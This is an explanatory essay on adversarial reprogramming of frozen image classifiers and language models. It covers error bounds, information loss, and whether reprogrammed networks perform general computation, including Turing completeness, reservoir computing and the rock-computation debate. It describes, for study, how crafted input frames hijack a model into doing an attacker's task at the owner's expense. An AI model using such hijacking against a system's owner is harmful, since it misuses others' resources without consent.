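The excess error is the difference in error between the trained wrapper and the best wrapper of the same kind. The term η is how far the trained wrapper's error on the training pictures is above the lowest possible, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Both counts are worst cases over 2n pictures.

Only the source labels that the classifier assigns to the new pictures count toward the number of relabelings. If the pictures produce 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, there are 10²⁰ possible free maps to ten answers instead of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Ye and colleagues also construct a family of two-answer tasks for which every learning method needs a number of examples proportional to the sum of the two logarithms, so the sum isn't just a product of the method of proof, at least for those tasks.

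The bound is very loose. For the rotated digits, the first two logarithms add up to 8.3. With δ at 5% and 3,200 pictures, the formula allows an excess error of 58 percentage points, although the wrapper picked the right rotation in every run with 50 pictures. It would take about 109,000 pictures to guarantee an excess of at most ten points. The 2018 frames had more adjustable numbers than there were training digits, and Ye and colleagues' limits for programs of that size are far above 100%.

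### Errors that more data can't remove

The second part of the analysis is more useful. It concerns the gap between the best possible wrapper and the best possible classifier of any kind. For each program, this gap is exactly

```
  (error of best free relabeling − lowest possible error)
+ (error of best allowed relabeling − error of best free relabeling)
```

and the remaining error is the smallest total that any program achieves. The first line is information lost because the network gives the same label to pictures that need different answers. The second is the cost of a label map that can't express the right rule.

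Both kinds of error appear in the small XOR network. It can't output x1 because it loses the information about which input was 1, and it can't compute "the inputs are equal" unless the label map can swap yes and no.

The rotated digits show both kinds too. With the digits left on their side and a free label map, the fully connected network's error had almost stopped falling by 3,200 training pictures, and nearly all the remaining error came from lost information. With free rotation and a single cut-off, the remaining error came from the label map.

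Ye and colleagues also ran an artificial test with 16 inputs in eight pairs. Each pair had one input with the answer 0 and one with the answer 1, and they flipped 10% of the answers at random. In one version, the program could swap the inputs within some pairs, and in the other, the label map could swap their answers. With eight training examples, the excess error was 4.8 points when two pairs could be swapped and 17.7 points when all eight could. It fell to zero by 256 examples. The two versions gave identical results because they contain the same classifiers.

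A second artificial test illustrates the split better. Merging the labels within two pairs raised the lowest achievable error from 10% to 20%, and so did forcing the label map to give one wrong answer in each of two pairs. These faults can't be told apart from the total error, but they could be from the two terms. Merging the labels gave an estimated information loss of 9.8 points, with none of the error attributed to the map. Forcing wrong answers gave a map's share of 10.0 points, with no information lost.

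Ye and colleagues then give an upper bound on the remaining error that resembles the Voice2Series result. It combines the source network's error, a measure of how that error changes on the new data, and a term for mismatched labels. In the heartbeat example with swapped answers, the mismatch is 100%, so the new bound doesn't wrongly imply success. But the mismatch depends on the ideal source label for each transformed picture, and a mosaic of DNA patches has no correct ImageNet label.

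### What the accounts imply for a narrow network

| Quantity | Available before training a program? | Implication for a narrowly trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment, blank frame | Yes | Predicted success in two cases that failed |
| Gradient alignment, trained frame | No | Low in the failed cases, but only afterwards |
| Error on the original task | Yes | Favourable if the original task is easy |
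| Distance W | Only for an untrained program | Unknown |
| Smallest eigenvalue, original data | Yes | Favourable if the network learned its task well |
| Patterns and relabelings | Usually only as upper limits | None without a specific network and wrapper |
| Information lost | Only for programs chosen in advance | Depends on which distinctions the labels keep |

The Voice2Series bound and the kernel account both suggest that source networks that are good at their original task should be easier to reprogram. Networks trained on a small task, such as reading digits, are often good at it because it is easier than ImageNet. In the AlexNet experiments, however, the version trained on ImageNet was much easier to reprogram than the versions trained on numerals. This doesn't necessarily contradict either theory, because a loose upper limit on error is compatible with failure, and Zheng and colleagues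 measured neither W nor the eigenvalues. But neither theory explains why training on a broader task should help.

Lost information is more relevant to success. Training on ten digits may teach a network to ignore differences that another task needs, and a frame may or may not recover them. One can measure this loss in advance with a blank frame. If the loss is small, a free label map will do well without an adversarial program. A large loss is much less informative. Zheng and colleagues found that networks with a blank frame often assigned nearly all the new pictures to one or a few labels, yet some of those networks later succeeded.

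Predicting failure requires showing that every possible program loses the information needed for the new task. Ye and colleagues could do this for four rotations by trying them all. A frame with thousands of adjustable numbers allows too many programs to try, and the proof that covers every program applies only to a network with one hidden layer after unlimited training on very simple data.

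## What "general computation" could mean here

Even if we could reliably predict which tasks a frozen network can perform, we would still have to determine whether its success counts as general computation. The term can mean at least four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about the network | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It can run any algorithm | One fixed network carries out every rule of a universal machine, on inputs of any length |
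| It can approximate any function of its input | Programs exist for arbitrary assignments of answers, even random ones |
| Its training produced features useful for many tasks | On many tasks, it beats a well-scaled untrained network with the same wrapper |
| It mixes its inputs in a rich, nonlinear way | A simple readout of its outputs beats the same readout of the raw input, even if the weights are random |

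### Parasitic computing and weird machines

Elsayed and colleagues compared reprogramming with two ways of misusing ordinary computers. One is parasitic computing, which makes another machine solve a problem through normal communication. In 2001, researchers at the University of Notre Dame split a hard logic problem into many small checks. They wrote each check into an internet message so that the message's checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors, was correct only if the check succeeded. Computers test the checksum of every incoming message, so the receiver's response showed whether the check had succeeded.

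The other comparison is with weird machines, which are programs that can be made to compute things their designers never intended by giving them crafted input. For example, an attacker who exploits a mistake in how a program handles memory can, in the worst case, run any code on the computer.

Adversarial reprogramming resembles weird machines and parasitic computing, because in all three, crafted data makes a system do a job its owner didn't choose. But as Elsayed and colleagues point out, reprogramming gives the attacker no access to the host computer. A weird machine can expose the full power of general-purpose hardware, but an adversarial frame around an image only changes the input to one network's fixed arithmetic. Parasitic computing is the closer match, because each receiving computer only adds up some numbers and compares the total, and the sender has to combine these small results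 into a solution.

### Why a classifier can't run every algorithm

The standard model of an algorithm is the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine by following instructions that describe it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computation in Physical Systems*, 2010). A universal machine needs unlimited memory, but a laptop can run any algorithm until it runs out of time or memory. A system that can imitate every Turing machine is called Turing complete.

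An ImageNet classifier lacks the time and memory to run every algorithm. Inception V3 passes each picture through a fixed sequence of layers and returns its scores. It can't take extra steps on a harder problem, and it keeps nothing from one picture to the next. Many algorithms need more steps as their input grows, and some never stop, so a network with a fixed number of layers can't imitate them all. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), networks with bounded depth or memory are not universal in this sense, but they can become universal if they apply the same module in a loop and have access to enough memory.

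A loop can make even a very simple component capable of general computation. Without its ReLUs and without any program, the small XOR network outputs 2 − s, which means "yes" unless both inputs are 1. This makes it a NAND gate, and engineers can build a whole computer from NAND gates, wires and storage. An outer program that queried this network repeatedly and stored the results could therefore run any algorithm that fits in its storage. However, no adversarial program can make the network compute XOR on its own, so the universality would come mostly from the outer program.

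### Counters, prompts and a transformer built by hand

Elsayed and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that recurrent networks, which feed some of their internal values back into themselves, might be open to much more general reprogramming. An attacker would need inputs that make the network perform a few operations: add one to a counter, subtract one from a counter, and, if a counter is zero, change which part of the input it reads. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such operations can be combined to carry out any algorithm. To add 3 and 4, for instance, the network would keep subtracting one from a counter that starts at 3 and adding one to a counter that starts at 4 until the first reached zero.

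The closest proof concerns transformers. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) (not the group behind the forecasting study) prove that a single transformer of fixed size can compute every computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt lists instructions for a machine with two tapes, A and B, whose cells hold 0 or 1. Each bit of input occupies two cells on tape A. The first always holds 1, to distinguish the input from blank tape, and the second holds the bit. This program reverses a single bit:

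```
0   AR      move right on tape A
1   A?4     if the cell holds 1, go to line 4
2   A1      write 1
3   #       halt
4   A0      write 0
5   #       halt
```

The full instruction language needs only 23 symbols. The transformer outputs each step as it performs it, and all of this output becomes part of its next input. From this record it can compute what the tapes hold and which instruction comes next. The growing text serves as memory, and each new symbol gives the network another pass through its layers. The proof depends on this step-by-step output. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that must answer without intermediate steps can't determine whether a string of arbitrary length contains an odd number of 1s.

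Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer's weights, rather than training them, to form an interpreter for the instruction language, much as the "if x then y, else z" network had a switch built into its weights. They also assume exact arithmetic, although the precision needed grows only slowly with the length of the computation. The theorem proves that some transformer can run any algorithm from its input, but it gives no reason to think that training a network on photographs, or even on text, produces such a transformer.

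*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) reports that with finite precision and inputs of unlimited length, accumulated errors prevent a transformer from imitating some Turing machines. It also reports that, under its model of random training, the probability of obtaining a suitable transformer with limited step-by-step output is zero. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a large gap between what transformers can represent and what they learn. To address this gap, the paper trains a small transformer to execute programs in a simplified programming language, so running programs is the model's original task.

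### A universal machine in a prompt

Two studies have used trained language models instead. Both rely on a Lag system, a simple model of computation from the 1960s. The kind they use reads the first two symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols at the end according to a rule, deletes the first symbol and repeats. With the rule "ab gives c", the string abba becomes bbac. Some sets of rules make a Lag system universal.

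*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) reports a prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro apply all 2,027 rules of one such system correctly. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) reports the same result for a version of Llama 4 and a system of 1,857 rules. A simple outer procedure shows the model two symbols at a time and adds the model's answer to the end of the string, which can grow without limit.

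Together, the model and this procedure are Turing complete. But the Llama prompt contains all the rules, so the proof only requires the model to find the right entry and copy out the result. A lookup table with 1,857 entries would work equally well in the same loop.

These systems still differ from reprogrammed classifiers because someone who knows an algorithm can write it as instructions for a universal machine, without examples of its correct output. Nobody can write a digit-reading frame from a description of the digits, so the 2018 frames had to come from a search guided by labelled pictures.

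### Any function of the input

A fixed classifier with a frame of fixed size can't be made to compute every function of its input either, which can be proved by counting. Suppose each of the 265,851 values in the 2018 digit frame can take 256 levels, as in an ordinary image file. There are then about 2 to the power of 2.1 million possible frames. That is fewer than the number of ways to assign ten answers to 650,000 different pictures, so some assignments have no frame that produces them.

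Universality theorems, such as the one Williams and colleagues proved for random networks with learned biases, avoid this limit by letting the network grow as the required accuracy rises.

A weaker claim, that a frame can produce a great many functions, is more plausible. Elsayed and colleagues cite a finding that, for some network settings, the number of different output patterns reachable by moving the input along a single path grows exponentially with the network's depth. This doesn't show whether those patterns include the one a new task needs. A practical test would be to assign random answers to the training pictures and measure how many of those answers a frame can fit. The CIFAR-10 results suggest the number would be modest, since the 2018 frames fitted the training photographs poorly even with the correct answers.

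### Features that serve many tasks

The claim about useful features is less ambitious and better supported. Elsayed and colleagues note that the early layers of image networks tend to develop similar filters, which respond to edges and stripes of a particular width and direction, even when the training data and objectives differ. Other researchers had already shown that a linear classifier can use a trained network's internal values for tasks the network wasn't trained on.

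Neither finding involves an adversarial program. The one-pass readout also did well on many image tasks without one, so reprogramming isn't needed to show that a network has useful features. Reprogramming adds information when a trained program recovers distinctions that the ordinary outputs don't show, as it did for house numbers.

This claim is about training, so testing it also requires a comparison with untrained networks and, for narrow networks, with different kinds of training. The AlexNet experiments made both comparisons, and only broad training produced features that worked well for the new task.

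### A bucket of water as a classifier

Rich mixing doesn't require training at all, or even a neural network. In *An introduction to reservoir computing*, te Vrugt (2024) begins with a bucket of water. Experimenters fed data into the bucket mechanically, recorded the surface of the water and used the recordings to classify the data. The bucket is a reservoir, a complicated system that researchers leave unchanged:

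```
new state = f( old state, new input )
answer    = readout( new state )
```

Training adjusts only the readout, usually by linear regression. *Recent Advances in Physical Reservoir Computing* (2018) reviews many systems that can take the place of f. Te Vrugt's examples include optical chips and a soft robot arm inspired by an octopus. The same reservoir can serve several tasks, each with its own readout.

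XOR shows why mixing helps. No weighted sum of x1 and x2 can separate the cases where exactly one input is 1 from the other two. If the reservoir's response also includes the product x1·x2, the readout x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 equals 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The reservoir can be built without reference to XOR, as long as it produces enough different nonlinear combinations of the inputs for some weighted sum of them to give the answer.

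According to te Vrugt, a suitable system should respond similarly to similar inputs and differently to clearly different ones, and the effect of old inputs should gradually fade. Some researchers add that the system should be close to chaos, but Herbert Jaeger, one of the founders of the field, calls this a "myth".

The feed-forward version of a reservoir, which has no memory of earlier inputs, is called an extreme learning machine. An untrained image classifier would be one if a readout were trained on the results of a single pass through it. The 2018 method instead fixes the readout in advance and trains a constant input. With the bucket, that would mean deciding beforehand which ripple stands for which digit, then looking for a steady way to shake the bucket that makes the right ripple appear.

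Elsayed and colleagues cite theory suggesting that very wide networks can perform tasks without specific training of their middle layers. Untrained networks with corrected normalisation succeed, as one would expect if much of what digit reading requires is nonlinear mixing.

### Does a rock compute?

A bucket of water can classify data, which raises the question of which physical systems can't. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, meaning every machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. John Searle reached a similar conclusion.

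The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a rock that warms up in the morning sun, passing through four temperatures. If the first and third stand for 0 and the second and fourth for 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, the same sequence as a NOT gate whose output feeds back into its input. Since all four temperatures are different, assigning 0 and 1 to them differently could produce any other four-bit sequence. If this counts as computation, saying that a network computes a new task under some encoding means very little.

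Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that the rock matches only one run of the machine. A system that implements a machine must also make the right transitions in situations that didn't arise. Whenever the system is in a state that stands for 0, it must move to one that stands for 1. The rock fails because it cools in the evening from the same temperatures it warmed from in the morning.

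Chalmers himself shows that Putnam's conclusion still holds for machines without input if the physical system has two modest additions, a clock that reliably steps through a series of states and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. He therefore also requires separate parts of the physical system to correspond to separate parts of the machine. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answers Chalmers by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system matches the trace of an automaton running a program.

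### How much the encoder and decoder do

Anyone assigning meanings to the rock's temperatures must already know the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, so the encoding contains the whole answer and can't help with a new question. A wrapper is different if researchers fix it before testing it on new examples, because the system must then respond correctly to inputs that played no part in choosing the encoding. The MNIST and splice-junction results meet this standard, but the 2018 counting results mostly don't, because their pictures repeat.

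Testing on new examples is not enough, though, because the program may perform the whole computation itself, as in the XOR cheat. The encoder and decoder must also be too weak to solve the task themselves. Qiu and colleagues can guarantee this because their encoder and decoder run in time proportional to the length of the input and output, and some computable functions take far longer than that.

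Some wrappers in reprogramming studies, such as the constant frame with a fixed label map and the image patches for DNA, provide a similar guarantee, but text programs with a five-token window do not.

Another experiment by Lewandowski and colleagues falls in between. They froze small networks with random weights and trained an encoder to turn each symbol of the Lag system into a vector and a decoder to turn vectors back into symbols. They tried three network designs with 30 sets of random weights each. With vectors of 64 numbers, the system learned to apply all 1,857 rules in every run. They conclude that training makes a language model easier to program but doesn't create its ability to compute.

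The random weights contain no information about the rules, so the whole rule table must come from the fitted encoder and decoder. The table holds at most about 15,000 bits, which fit easily in the 16,000 entries of the vectors for 249 symbols and a stop sign. The system also rounds each output to the nearest valid vector, which removes small errors. But the encoder handles one symbol at a time, so the random network has to act as a reservoir and combine the two symbols in each rule.

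This encoding is still very different from the rock's. The researchers checked every rule, including those that a particular run might never use. They also need to fit the encoder and decoder only once, because any later algorithm is part of the input string, whereas a reprogrammed classifier needs a new wrapper for each task.

### Training a small model instead

Since reprogramming needs labelled examples of the new task, someone who wants a digit reader could use the same examples to train a small model. For MNIST, the small model is clearly the better choice, since even LeNet-5 is more accurate than the reprogrammed networks. Training a frame also takes a lot of computation. For Inception V3, it took 24 million runs through the whole network, each with a gradient to calculate. Afterwards, every new digit still has to go through all of Inception V3.

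A fixed reservoir has the same drawback. *Reservoir computing with simple oscillators* (2018) explains that it contains parts the task doesn't need, so we should expect it to be larger than a fully trained equivalent. Ye and colleagues stress that the number of values to train depends mainly on the size of the new task's inputs and outputs, not the size of the source network. This is an advantage over fine-tuning a large network, but not necessarily over training a small one.

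The source network can still be worth using when labelled examples are scarce, as in the splice-junction test. There, the architecture and earlier training of most of the photograph classifiers provided something the small models couldn't learn from so few examples.

Reprogramming may also be useful when someone can't change the network or doesn't pay to run it. The connections inside a physical device can be hard to adjust, but one device can do several jobs with different readouts. Elsayed and colleagues hoped for similar savings from sharing one trained network among many tasks. An attacker can leave most of the computing to the provider, but that saves little if the provider charges for every query.
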